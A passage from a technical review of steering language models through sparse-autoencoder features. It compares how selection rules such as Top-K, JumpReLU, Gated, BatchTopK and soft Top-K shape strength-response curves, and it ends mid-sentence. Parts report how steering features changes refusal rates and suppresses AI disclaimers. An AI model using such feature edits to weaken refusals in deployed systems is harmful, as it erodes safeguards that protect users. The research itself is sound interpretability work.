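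Real transformers also have normalisation steps, which rescale the activation vector to a standard size before each layer uses it and again before the model computes its logits. As α grows, $\alpha v$ makes up more of the vector, until rescaling leaves only the direction of $v$. The logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top$, where LN is the normalisation and $W$ now stands for the matrix that produces the transformer's logits. In this limit, the prompt no longer influences the output, and increasing α further has no effect.

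This limit applies to any direction added at every token position, including SAE decoder directions. The rest of the theory is less certain to apply to them. In the simplified model, individual tokens would still rise and fall in the same way if $M(z)$ were replaced by the amount by which a decoder direction raises the logit of $z$. But a difference of means is certain to raise the concept's own tokens most in that model, while an SAE feature may not. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors leave SAEs to future work, so applying their curves to feature steering is an inference.

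### Tests on eleven language models

The tests of these predictions covered 11 language models, ranging from a few million to several billion parameters, and 12 concepts such as joy, evil, medicine and coding. Each concept had 500 responses that expressed it and 500 that did not. The steered layer was most often a middle one.

Single-token probabilities rose and fell as predicted, and at high strength a few tokens dominated. For example, steering towards joy at strength 200 put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most probable next tokens. In theory, the dominant tokens should be those with the most extreme log-odds $M$, but this was generally true only for steering at the final layer.

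They measured the concept's probability by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and having another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves of probability against strength were S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted.

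*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* points out that sampling can hide the gradual part of a strength-response curve. Suppose steering raises the chance that a reply contains the concept from 0.1% to 1%. Despite this tenfold increase, a sample of 32 completions of one prompt would still miss the concept 72% of the time, compared with 97% before. The measured curve would probably be flat over this range, then appear to switch on once the concept became common enough to show up in the sample. A flat start is therefore weak evidence for a dead zone unless the researcher has also looked at the probabilities.

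### Small SAE edits have proportional effects

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on short tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple arithmetic. They added a multiple of an SAE feature's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt and recorded the log-probability of the answer.

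They compared the measured effect of each edit with the effect predicted from the gradient, which gives the rate of change for an infinitely small edit. If the model responds in proportion to the edit, the two should agree. Edit size was measured in standard deviations of the activation along the edited direction across similar prompts. For edits of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models, so the typical response had no dead zone in which small edits do nothing.

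The gradient's predictions became less accurate as the edits grew. When the edit equaled the feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Practical steering often uses even larger edits. For example, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum.

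The type of SAE matters little for this result, because the language model does all the computation after the edit, and the operations in these models, including normalisation and attention, are all smooth functions. Guo and colleagues note that a discontinuous threshold in the SAE's encoder can affect the size of an edit but not the gradient of the model's response to it. In additive steering, the researcher sets the size of the edit directly, so the log-probabilities of a fixed text change continuously with steering strength.

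Behaviour can appear to switch suddenly even when log-probability changes in proportion to steering strength. When a log-probability rises at a constant rate, the probability is multiplied by the same factor at each step. Three tenfold increases would take a reply from 0.01% to 10%, and in a sample of 32, only the last increase would probably be noticeable. Guo and colleagues measured the probability of a given answer and did not sample text, so their result explains the start of the curve but not what a user would see at higher strengths.

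### Thresholds without a selection rule

Flips between options are easiest to study in an image classifier, which has only a fixed list of labels to choose from. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an SAE on the last layer before classification in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. This SAE used an L1 penalty and allowed negative activations, so Top-K played no part. Flovik then suppressed single features by permanently changing the classifier's weights:

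$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation entry $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the feature's decoder direction. The edit shrinks each weight according to how much the feature contributes to its activation entry.

Steering the feature associated with churches left ResNet-18's accuracy on church images stable at low α but reduced it sharply past a critical strength. Accuracy on other classes remained high. Steering the features for the other nine classes produced similar curves, with different critical strengths. The vision transformer's curves were also similar.

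The logit for "church" changes linearly with α as long as no factor in the formula has reached zero. The label changes only when another class's logit overtakes the church logit. If the church logit starts at 10 and falls by 1 per unit of α, while the best competitor stays at 4, the label remains "church" until α = 6. The label therefore has a dead zone below α = 6, even though the logit has none. Accuracy over many images falls steeply if most of them have similar margins, and more gradually if their margins vary.

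Flovik distinguishes two thresholds, one for each of these quantities. The first, $\alpha_{\mathrm{crit}}$, is the strength at which the correct class's logit, excluding its constant bias term, reaches zero on a given image. The second, $\alpha_{50\%}$, is the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%. The two were close in ResNet-18 but further apart in the vision transformer. Flovik suggests that the transformer's logits are less concentrated on one class, so another class overtakes the correct one sooner.

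Flovik describes the method as "continuous modulation", which is accurate for the logits, but the label of a single image either changes or stays the same. Because the edit changes weights in the last layer, the experiment is evidence about the final choice between options, not about how a language model's later layers would respond to a steered activation.

The thresholds that Khan and colleagues measured in language models don't clearly support a similar picture. Of the 88 Gemma-2-2B features that reached the 10-point threshold, 23 did so at a coefficient of 2, 39 at 3 and 25 at 5. Khan and colleagues tested no coefficients between these, so the true thresholds could be spread evenly over this range. The thresholds also don't measure how steep the curve is where it crosses 10 points.

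A check with other thresholds is more informative about steepness. For a larger SAE on the same layer, Khan and colleagues varied the required increase in refusals and counted the features that never reached it at any tested coefficient:

| Required increase in refusals | Features that never reached it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3% |
| 10 points | 11% |
| 20 points | 30% |

About a quarter of the features raised refusals by at least 5 points but never by 20, so the required increase matters more than it would if every feature acted as a switch. Some of these features may have had larger effects that the keyword classifier missed, especially at high coefficients, where the text often broke down. But the data look more like weak, partial control than all-or-nothing control.

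Khan and colleagues attribute the differences between features to decoder geometry. If two decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ units of one also pushes the activation by about $\alpha c$ along the other. Steering a feature with many close neighbours therefore activates them too, and if they also promote refusal, the model reaches the threshold at a lower coefficient.

The evidence for this is correlational. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, features in denser neighbourhoods had lower thresholds, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B (between −0.16 and −0.27), and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues suspect that these weaker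 results come from the BatchTopK training of the Llama and Qwen SAEs, but the two models also differ from Gemma in many other ways.

### When steering replaces one behaviour with another

A score for a single behaviour can also fall because the model has started doing something else. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose sorting features by how their effects change over a range of coefficients. A monotonic response keeps moving in one direction. In a mode switch, a different behaviour replaces the original one while the text remains coherent. In a breakdown, the score falls because the text has become degenerate.

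For a mode switch, they require that at some coefficient the rate of the original behaviour is at least 30 percentage points below its peak, fewer than 10% of outputs are degenerate, and the text's average negative log-probability per token under the unsteered model is less than twice the baseline. The last condition excludes text that is too improbable under the unsteered model.

Their main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and a Top-K SAE, but they added decoder directions straight to the activation vector at every token, so the edits did not pass through Top-K selection. They tested positive and negative coefficients with magnitudes up to 1,000, in a layer where activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577. Feature 26221 was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and feature 22082 on text about humans creating art.

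| Coefficient | Replies with an AI disclaimer (feature 26221) | Replies with philosophical vocabulary (feature 22082) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 98.6% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 91.7% |

Feature 22082 had an essentially monotonic effect, apart from a small decline at the top of the range. Amplifying the disclaimer feature made disclaimers less frequent. At +500, the model often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Someone who measured only disclaimers might conclude that the feature had stopped working. A third feature, 2932, also appeared to peak and decline, but at +1,000 the model had broken down, and 88.9% of its outputs were word loops or jumbled text.

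The switch to the philosopher's voice was only partly coherent. At +500, 12 of 96 replies had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, and the feature did not meet the formal conditions for a mode switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner switch in Gemma-2-2B when they steered feature 3997 with a coefficient of −200. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model referred to itself as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was almost as varied as in unsteered text. They then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch.

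The tested coefficients are too far apart to show whether these changes were sudden or gradual. In Qwen, one step was about a third of the average length of the activation vector, and the philosopher's voice could have appeared anywhere between 0 and +500.

To find the upper end of the usable range, researchers often use filters that look for very short replies, repeated words or long runs of one character. In this experiment, such a filter flagged none of the replies for the disclaimer feature at +500, although most of them repeated whole phrases. Usable ranges based on these filters are therefore probably too wide.

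Some of the damage at high strength comes from the size of the edit alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen along random directions at a coefficient of −1,000, and lexical diversity fell to 0.65 of its normal value. Steering with a philosophy of mind feature at the same coefficient caused the same drop. The content of the text still differed, so size isn't the whole explanation, but damage from large edits limits how far a researcher can increase the strength along almost any direction.

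### Side effects when the strength doubles

One study, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), compares how side effects grow in SAEs with different selection rules. It uses several SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its own method, also called ScopeSAE, estimates for every token which layer matters most for the prediction and trains a single Top-K SAE on the activations from those layers. The baselines included ordinary Top-K and ReLU SAEs trained on one fixed layer.

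To steer, they added a fixed amount to a feature's activation after selection, decoded the edited code and wrote the result back into the model. They did this at strengths 10 and 20 and report how much each side effect grew between the two:

| Side effect | ScopeSAE (uses Top-K) | Ordinary Top-K | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity relative to the unsteered model | 1.60× | 4.34× | 1.67× |
| Change in the entropy of predictions | 1.73× | 1.75× | 2.64× |
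| Change in the final activation vector | 2.08× | 2.15× | 3.04× |
| Changes in the most probable token | 1.38× | 1.41× | 1.93× |

(Zeng and colleagues label the last two rows as cosine similarity and the share of top predictions that stay the same. Both of those should fall at higher strength, so the ratios presumably refer to the losses.)

The selection rule alone can't explain the differences in how quickly the four measures grew with steering strength. ScopeSAE had the slowest growth on all four, even though it also uses Top-K. The perplexity figure for ordinary Top-K looks like evidence of a narrow usable range, but the other three measures grew more slowly with ordinary Top-K than with ReLU. Zeng and colleagues also made their edits after selection, so no edit had to cross a selection boundary.

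Perplexity also exaggerates differences because it is the exponential of cross-entropy. A 4.34-fold increase in perplexity corresponds to a rise in cross-entropy of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ReLU. If the increase in cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength, as in the theory for small edits, doubling the strength quadruples that increase even if there is no threshold. Zeng and colleagues describe ScopeSAE's side effects as growing approximately linearly, but two strengths are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Strength 10 also may not change the activations by the same amount in each SAE, because ScopeSAE rescales every activation vector before encoding it and reverses the rescaling afterwards.

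### Telling the causes apart

Most all-or-nothing effects would therefore appear in an SAE without Top-K, and several would appear without any SAE. Softmax and sampling can make an effect start flat and then rise steeply, and when there are only a few options to choose from, a gradual change in logits can suddenly change the label. The changes of voice in Qwen and Gemma, and the collapse into repetition at high strengths, happened under edits that bypassed the selection rule. The kind of dead zone that the encoder creates when a researcher edits before selection does require Top-K or another rule with a hard cut-off.

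A researcher could distinguish the two kinds of flat start by keeping the text fixed, editing a single token position at several very small strengths, and recording log-probabilities instead of sampled replies. If softmax and sampling cause the flat start, the log-probabilities will normally change in proportion to the strength from the beginning, as they did for Guo and colleagues. If Top-K is blocking the edit, the log-probabilities will stay identical to the unsteered values until the feature crosses the selection boundary, and will then jump. The layers after the edit respond smoothly, so such a jump would have to come from the edit itself.

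## Selecting features by threshold instead of by count

Under Top-K, whether a feature stays active depends on the scores of all the other features. The main alternatives compare each score with a threshold, so strengthening one feature can't deactivate another. SAE researchers proposed these rules mainly to get better reconstructions from the same number of active features, and the papers that introduced them don't measure strength-response curves. We therefore have to infer how the rules affect an edit mostly from their formulas.

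### One problem with three penalties

Sparse coding means rebuilding a vector from a few directions on a given list. *AbsTopK* proves that ReLU, JumpReLU (a hard threshold) and Top-K each solve the same step of this task under a different penalty. A standard sparse-coding algorithm, the proximal gradient method, starts with every activation at zero. It computes a score $u_i$ for each feature, which measures how far the input points along that feature's direction. It then looks for activations that stay close to the scores while keeping a penalty low:

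$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - u \rVert_2^2 + \text{penalty}(z)$$

The full algorithm repeats these two operations many times, whereas an SAE encoder does them once and computes the scores with weights learned for that purpose.

| Penalty | Resulting activation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| λ times the sum of the activations (L1) | $\max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0)$ | Shifted ReLU, a soft threshold |
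| λ times the number of active features (L0) | $u_i$ if $u_i \ge \sqrt{2\lambda}$, otherwise 0 | JumpReLU, a hard threshold |
| No charge, but at most k active features | $\max(u_i,\, 0)$ if $u_i$ is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | Top-K |

The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so the best solution lowers each activation by λ and sets to zero any that would become negative. The L0 penalty adds λ for each active feature, regardless of how strongly it is active. Setting a feature with score $u$ to zero adds $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ to the error, so keeping it lowers the total loss only if $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ exceeds λ, which gives the cut-off $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A feature that stays active keeps its full score, because lowering its activation would not reduce the penalty. Top-K instead keeps the K features with the highest scores, also at their full values.

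The jump therefore comes from limiting how many features are active instead of how large their activations are. When a feature first becomes active, its activation is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ under a fixed penalty per active feature, whereas it rises continuously from zero under the L1 penalty.

One step solves the sparse-coding problem only if the decoder directions are orthogonal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that in this case the L1 code lowers a feature's activation by a constant, while Top-K returns it in full. Real SAEs have far more directions than dimensions, so their codes are approximations. The ordinary ReLU also has no built-in λ. In a ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty acts during training, and the encoder's learned offset can subtract from the activation.

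### The six-feature example with thresholds

The earlier example had pre-activations of 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. A hard threshold of 2.0, which corresponds to λ = 2, keeps features 1, 2 and 3 at their full scores, exactly as Top-K did with k = 3. A soft threshold of 1.0, which corresponds to λ = 1, gives activations of 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.2, 0 and 0. The researcher again adds δ to feature 4's score before the rule acts. The table shows feature 4's activation:

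| δ | Hard threshold of 2.0 | Soft threshold of 1.0 | Soft threshold of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The hard threshold leaves a dead zone up to δ = 0.8, after which feature 4 jumps to 2.0. Under Top-K, the dead zone lasted until δ = 1.8 and the jump was to 3.0. Feature 3 keeps its activation of 3.0 throughout because feature 4 no longer displaces it. With a soft threshold of 1.0, feature 4's activation is 0.2 + δ, with no dead zone or jump.

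The last column shows that the position of the cut-off determines the dead zone and its hardness determines the jump. A soft threshold of 2.0 has the same dead zone as a hard threshold of 2.0, but the activation then rises from zero instead of jumping. Feature 4 has no dead zone at a soft threshold of 1.0 only because its score was already above 1.0. Features 5 and 6 would still have dead zones of 0.2 and 0.9.

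A hard threshold can cause a larger jump than Top-K. When feature $f$ crosses its threshold $\theta$, the decoder's output changes by $\theta\, d_f$, which has length 2.0 in the example if $d_f$ is a unit vector. The Top-K jump had length only 1.3 when features 3 and 4 had similar decoder directions. With a threshold, no feature drops out to offset the gain from feature 4.

Under a hard threshold, as under Top-K, clamping after selection can push two almost identical tokens apart. A soft threshold avoids this by giving similar tokens similar edits. For example, with a soft threshold of 2.0, scores of 1.9 and 2.1 give activations of 0 and 0.1, so clamping feature 4 to 2.0 adds 2.0 units on the first token and 1.9 on the second.

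With a soft threshold, raising feature 4's score by δ where the feature is active raises its activation by δ. Once the researcher adds back the reconstruction error, the activation vector is $x + \delta\, d_4$, which is additive steering with α = δ. A soft threshold therefore makes an edit before selection at best as smooth as additive steering, which is already smooth with any SAE.

The example applies every rule to the same scores. SAEs trained under different rules would learn different features and produce different scores, so the example compares the rules but not the SAEs trained with them.

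### ReLU with an L1 penalty

In a ReLU SAE, features enter smoothly, as described above. *Spark Transformer* (2025), which builds sparse layers into language models, also uses a soft threshold, because a hard threshold's discontinuity can hinder gradient-based training.

The drawback is shrinkage. During training, reconstruction error pushes a feature's activation up towards the value that best rebuilds the input, but the L1 penalty pulls it down, so it settles below that value. Subtracting a constant also shrinks weak activations proportionally more. In the example, a soft threshold of 1.0 removes 20% of feature 1's score and 83% of feature 4's.

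*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the shrinkage with Gao and colleagues' test, which searches for better activation values. The improved values were nearly a quarter higher on average and closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap. When Gao and colleagues ran the test on language model SAEs, better values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and Top-K, so the penalty probably causes other harm besides shrinkage.

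Shrinkage distorts the size of a steering edit but doesn't make the edit abrupt. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to a token, but the SAE feature's activation is only 4. Clamping the feature to zero removes 4 units and leaves 1 in the reconstruction error, which the researcher adds back. Doubling the activation adds 4 units instead of 5. Additive steering doesn't use the feature's activation, so shrinkage doesn't directly affect it.

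*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a toy example to explain why a ReLU SAE can't simply avoid the problem. In the example, a feature's score is high when its concept is present. When the concept is absent, the score is low but sometimes still positive, and ReLU lets these positive scores through as false alarms. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also lowers every genuine activation by the same amount. A hard threshold can remove the false alarms without changing the genuine activations. This is a good argument for using a threshold when the goal is accurate reconstruction, but the threshold reintroduces the jump.

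### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid shrinkage by splitting the encoder's work in two. A gate score $g_i$ decides whether feature $i$ is active, and a magnitude score $m_i$ decides how strongly:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

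The L1 penalty applies only to positive gate scores, so it doesn't shrink the magnitudes. Because a yes-or-no gate provides no gradient for training, the loss includes another term that trains the gate scores to reconstruct the input by themselves. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can't distort the decoder directions. It adds 50% more compute to each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary ReLU SAEs 50% more features to keep the comparison fair.

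Even so, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at any given number of active features in tests on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, they needed only half as many active features for comparable quality. In a blind study of 342 features, human raters found the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature's magnitude. This corrected the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the Gated SAE. They conclude that most of the Gated SAE's benefit comes from learning better encoder and decoder directions. If so, the choice of selection rule could matter even for additive steering, although a direction that is better for reconstruction isn't necessarily better for control.

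A researcher can edit a Gated SAE before selection in more than one way. Suppose feature 4 has a magnitude score of 1.2 and a gate score of −0.8, which corresponds to a hard threshold of 2.0:

- Raising only the gate score has no effect up to 0.8. The activation then becomes 1.2 and stays there however far the gate score rises, so the edit is a pure on/off switch.
- Raising only the magnitude score has no effect at any strength, because the gate stays closed.
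- Raising both by the same amount reproduces the hard threshold, with a jump to 2.0 at δ = 0.8.
- Holding the gate open and varying the magnitude gives any activation from zero upwards without a jump, just as clamping after selection would.

A researcher can therefore use the same SAE to turn a feature on or off by editing its gate score, or to adjust its strength by editing its magnitude score. In the standard design, the two scores share their weights apart from a scale and an offset for each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that a Gated SAE of this kind is mathematically the same as a JumpReLU SAE, although the two are trained differently.

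### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE has one score per feature and learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features. The difficulty is that a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, so the loss offers no gradient for adjusting it. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change, because some scores lie close to the threshold. In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average loss:

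$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[I_i \mid u_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often feature $i$'s score falls at the threshold, and $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction would be if the feature dropped out there. Training raises the threshold if the average loss in reconstruction is smaller than λ and lowers it if the loss is larger. In practice, the gradient is estimated from scores within a narrow window around the threshold, using a technique called a straight-through estimator.

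Training therefore sets the threshold where a barely active feature reduces reconstruction error just enough to offset its sparsity penalty. It doesn't consider whether a weaker activation would be useful for a gentle edit. A low threshold does allow gentler edits, because the feature's activation jumps from zero to $\theta_i$ when it turns on. This jump is also the same size on every token, so a researcher could read it from the trained SAE before steering, whereas under Top-K it changes from token to token.

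Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and Top-K SAEs with about 131,000 features each on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured fidelity by how much the model's predictions worsened when they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. At a given average number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs and at least as faithful as Top-K SAEs, often slightly more so. Human and automated ratings of interpretability were similar for all three. The researchers call the overall gain mild and say it is unclear how well such measures reflect usefulness for tasks like model control.

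*Gemma Scope* (2024) adopted JumpReLU for its public collection because of this slight advantage, and because the number of active features can vary between tokens. The advantage doesn't carry over to every setting. *D-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, and in the layers below Top-K explained slightly more variance with fewer or about as many active features:

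| Layer | Top-K: variance explained | Top-K: active features | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.6% | 64 | 98.0% | 94.2 |
| 14 | 97.2% | 64 | 96.1% | 62.6 |
| 20 | 96.0% | 64 | 95.9% | 111.7 |
| 26 | 94.3% | 64 | 93.6% | 117.9 |

The larger difference was in feature utilisation, which in these four layers was between 56% and 69% for Top-K but below 4% for JumpReLU. Top-K would therefore give a multiplier more features to act on here. The gap may be due more to how *D-Scope* trained its JumpReLU SAEs than to the selection rule itself, since other JumpReLU SAEs have had few dead features.

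With a threshold, disturbing the scores can change how many features are active as well as which ones. Baker and Li trained JumpReLU SAEs with random noise added to the scores, aiming for an average of 256 active features. They got averages of only 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and overshot the target by 30% at a lower level. Top-K would have kept the number at 256 and changed only which features were active. Similarly, if a researcher adds a large vector to the activation before running the encoder, many more or many fewer features could pass a threshold, whereas Top-K would still select the same number.

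### BatchTopK

BatchTopK keeps Top-K's direct control over the average number of active features but lets the number vary between tokens. During training, it keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). As in Top-K, the training loss needs no sparsity penalty, only a reconstruction term and a term to prevent dead features.

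Suppose a batch contains the example token and a second token with scores of 6.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 3, the batch has six active features in total. The six largest scores are 6.0, 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so the example token gets four active features and the second token gets two. Feature 4 is now active at 1.2 without any edit, because the second token has only two active features instead of three.

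This would be an awkward rule to steer with, since strengthening a feature on one token could switch off a feature on an unrelated token in the same batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the shared budget with a single fixed threshold. For each of several batches they record the smallest activation that survived, and they use the average of these values:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\right]$$

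Once trained, a BatchTopK SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE whose features all share one threshold, θ. Editing a feature before selection displaces no other feature, but the edited feature still stays at zero until its value passes θ, then jumps to θ. A shared threshold may suit some features badly. If a feature's typical activations are only just above θ, almost all of its normal range is either off or close to the jump.

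Bussmann and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, with an average of k = 16, 32 or 64 active features per token. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than Top-K on both models, activating a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma-2-2B it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but substituting its reconstructions into the model degraded the model's predictions less than substituting JumpReLU's only at k = 16. BatchTopK has since become a common baseline, for instance in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026).

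### Changing the rule on a trained SAE

Swapping the selection rule in a Top-K SAE to make it smoother may not work without retraining. "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" reports early experiments that applied BatchTopK to an SAE trained with Top-K, and Top-K to one trained with BatchTopK. Both combinations performed poorly, and the paper concludes that the rule shapes what the SAE learns during training. The evidence comes from a single set of runs, and the paper warns that the results might depend on the set-up.

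Gao and colleagues tested this in more detail by replacing the selection rule in trained Top-K SAEs with either a different k or a fixed hard threshold. The fixed threshold reconstructed as well as Top-K when the average number of active features was below the training value, but worse when it was above. Top-K also deteriorated once k was much larger than in training. They interpret this as overfitting to k, which could also explain the failed swap, because BatchTopK gives some tokens many more than k features.

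They found a remedy, but it has to be applied during training. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k active features and given one eighth of the weight, made the two rules almost interchangeable after training, but made reconstruction at k itself slightly worse. ReLU SAEs did not need this remedy, because they gave the same trade-off between error and number of active features when either rule was substituted after training.

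Replacing Top-K with a fixed threshold can therefore work if the average number of active features stays near the training value. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Llama Scope* for 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained with Top-K and then set a threshold that keeps K features active on average. One of their reasons was that a feature should not stay inactive merely because others are stronger. Their conversion removes this competition, so an edit no longer displaces other features. The dead zone and the jump remain, because the new rule is also a hard threshold.

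Removing the jump would require a soft threshold, which none of these experiments tried. In the six-feature example, a soft threshold of 2.0 would reduce activations of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0 to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The decoder was trained on the full values, so the reconstruction would lose half of the total activation.

For steering, that loss might not matter. The researcher could decode the code with and without the edit, using the soft threshold both times, and add only the difference to the original activation vector. The missing half would cancel out. The result is additive steering with a dead zone: if the feature starts below the threshold, the edit has no effect until it lifts the feature above it. Adding the decoder direction directly, or clamping after selection, has the same effect without the dead zone and without changing the selection rule. The better reason to choose another rule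 is that it might lead the SAE to learn more useful features, which requires training a new SAE.

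## Soft, adaptive and signed versions of Top-K

A soft threshold removes the jump at the selection boundary, but it also shrinks every activation. Several other designs relax Top-K by selecting features partially, choosing k separately for each input, or keeping strongly negative scores as well as strongly positive ones.

Partial selection could smooth the effect of an edit made before selection, but only if the SAE still uses it during steering. An SAE that switches to hard selection after training responds as abruptly as an ordinary Top-K SAE.

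### Soft selection

Ordinary Top-K in effect multiplies a score by 1 if it selects the feature and by 0 if it doesn't. A soft Top-K operator uses weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A temperature $T$ controls how sharply the operator separates high scores from low ones, and as $T$ approaches zero, the weights approach those of the hard rule. A simple version gives a feature with score $u_i$ the weight

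$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - b)/T}}$$

and chooses $b$ so that the weights add up to k. In the six-feature example, the scores are 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, with k = 3. If $T$ = 0.5 and the researcher adds δ to feature 4's score, the activations are:

| δ | Feature 3, hard | Feature 4, hard | Feature 3, soft | Feature 4, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
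| 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Under the soft rule, feature 4 has no dead zone or jump, and feature 3 fades gradually. But all six features have nonzero activations, so the code is no longer sparse.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, use a soft operator of this general kind to learn how many features each input needs. A small network reads the activation vector $x$ and predicts

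$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max} \cdot \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x)),$$

where σ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and $k_{\max}$ is twice the intended average. Hard Top-K would give this network no gradient to learn from, because k has to be a whole number. The soft operator accepts fractional values, so training can adjust $\hat{k}$ in small steps. A penalty on the average of $\hat{k}$ stops the SAE from simply activating everything.

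Stępień and colleagues use soft Top-K for most of training, but the finished SAE uses hard Top-K, with $\hat{k}$ rounded to a whole number. They found that at low temperatures the SAE could store information in features with tiny but nonzero weights, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code. They therefore freeze the network that predicts $\hat{k}$ near the end of training and switch to hard Top-K. For Gemma-2-2B, this final phase took 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

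Selection was barely soft even before the switch, because they used a temperature of 0.0001. In the simple version above, that temperature would confine the whole exchange between features 3 and 4 to about 0.002 units of δ.

### What a variable k does to an edit

In a trained SoftSAE, an edit before selection produces the same kind of dead zone and jump as in a Top-K SAE, but their sizes depend on $\hat{k}$. In the example, lowering $\hat{k}$ from 3 to 2 lengthens feature 4's dead zone from 1.8 to 2.8 and raises its jump from 3.0 to 4.0. With a $\hat{k}$ of 4, the feature is active without any edit.

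Stępień and colleagues found that $\hat{k}$ was lowest for images of a single object, often a bird, on a plain background and highest for images with text or several objects. Other things being equal, a researcher would therefore need a larger δ to switch on an inactive feature for a simple image than for a cluttered one.

If the researcher instead edits the activation vector before encoding, $\hat{k}$ itself can change, perhaps unpredictably. When Stępień and colleagues covered parts of complex images with black rectangles, $\hat{k}$ fell less than when they blurred those parts or painted over them in the style of the background. They suspect that the network partly treats sharp artificial edges as information. A steering vector is also an artificial change, so it might raise or lower $\hat{k}$ for reasons unrelated to the concept it represents.

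They did not test steering at different strengths, but they ran two benchmarks that delete features. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the benchmark discussed earlier, a classifier might wrongly rely on gender to tell professors from nurses. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that comes from deleting the SAE's gender features:

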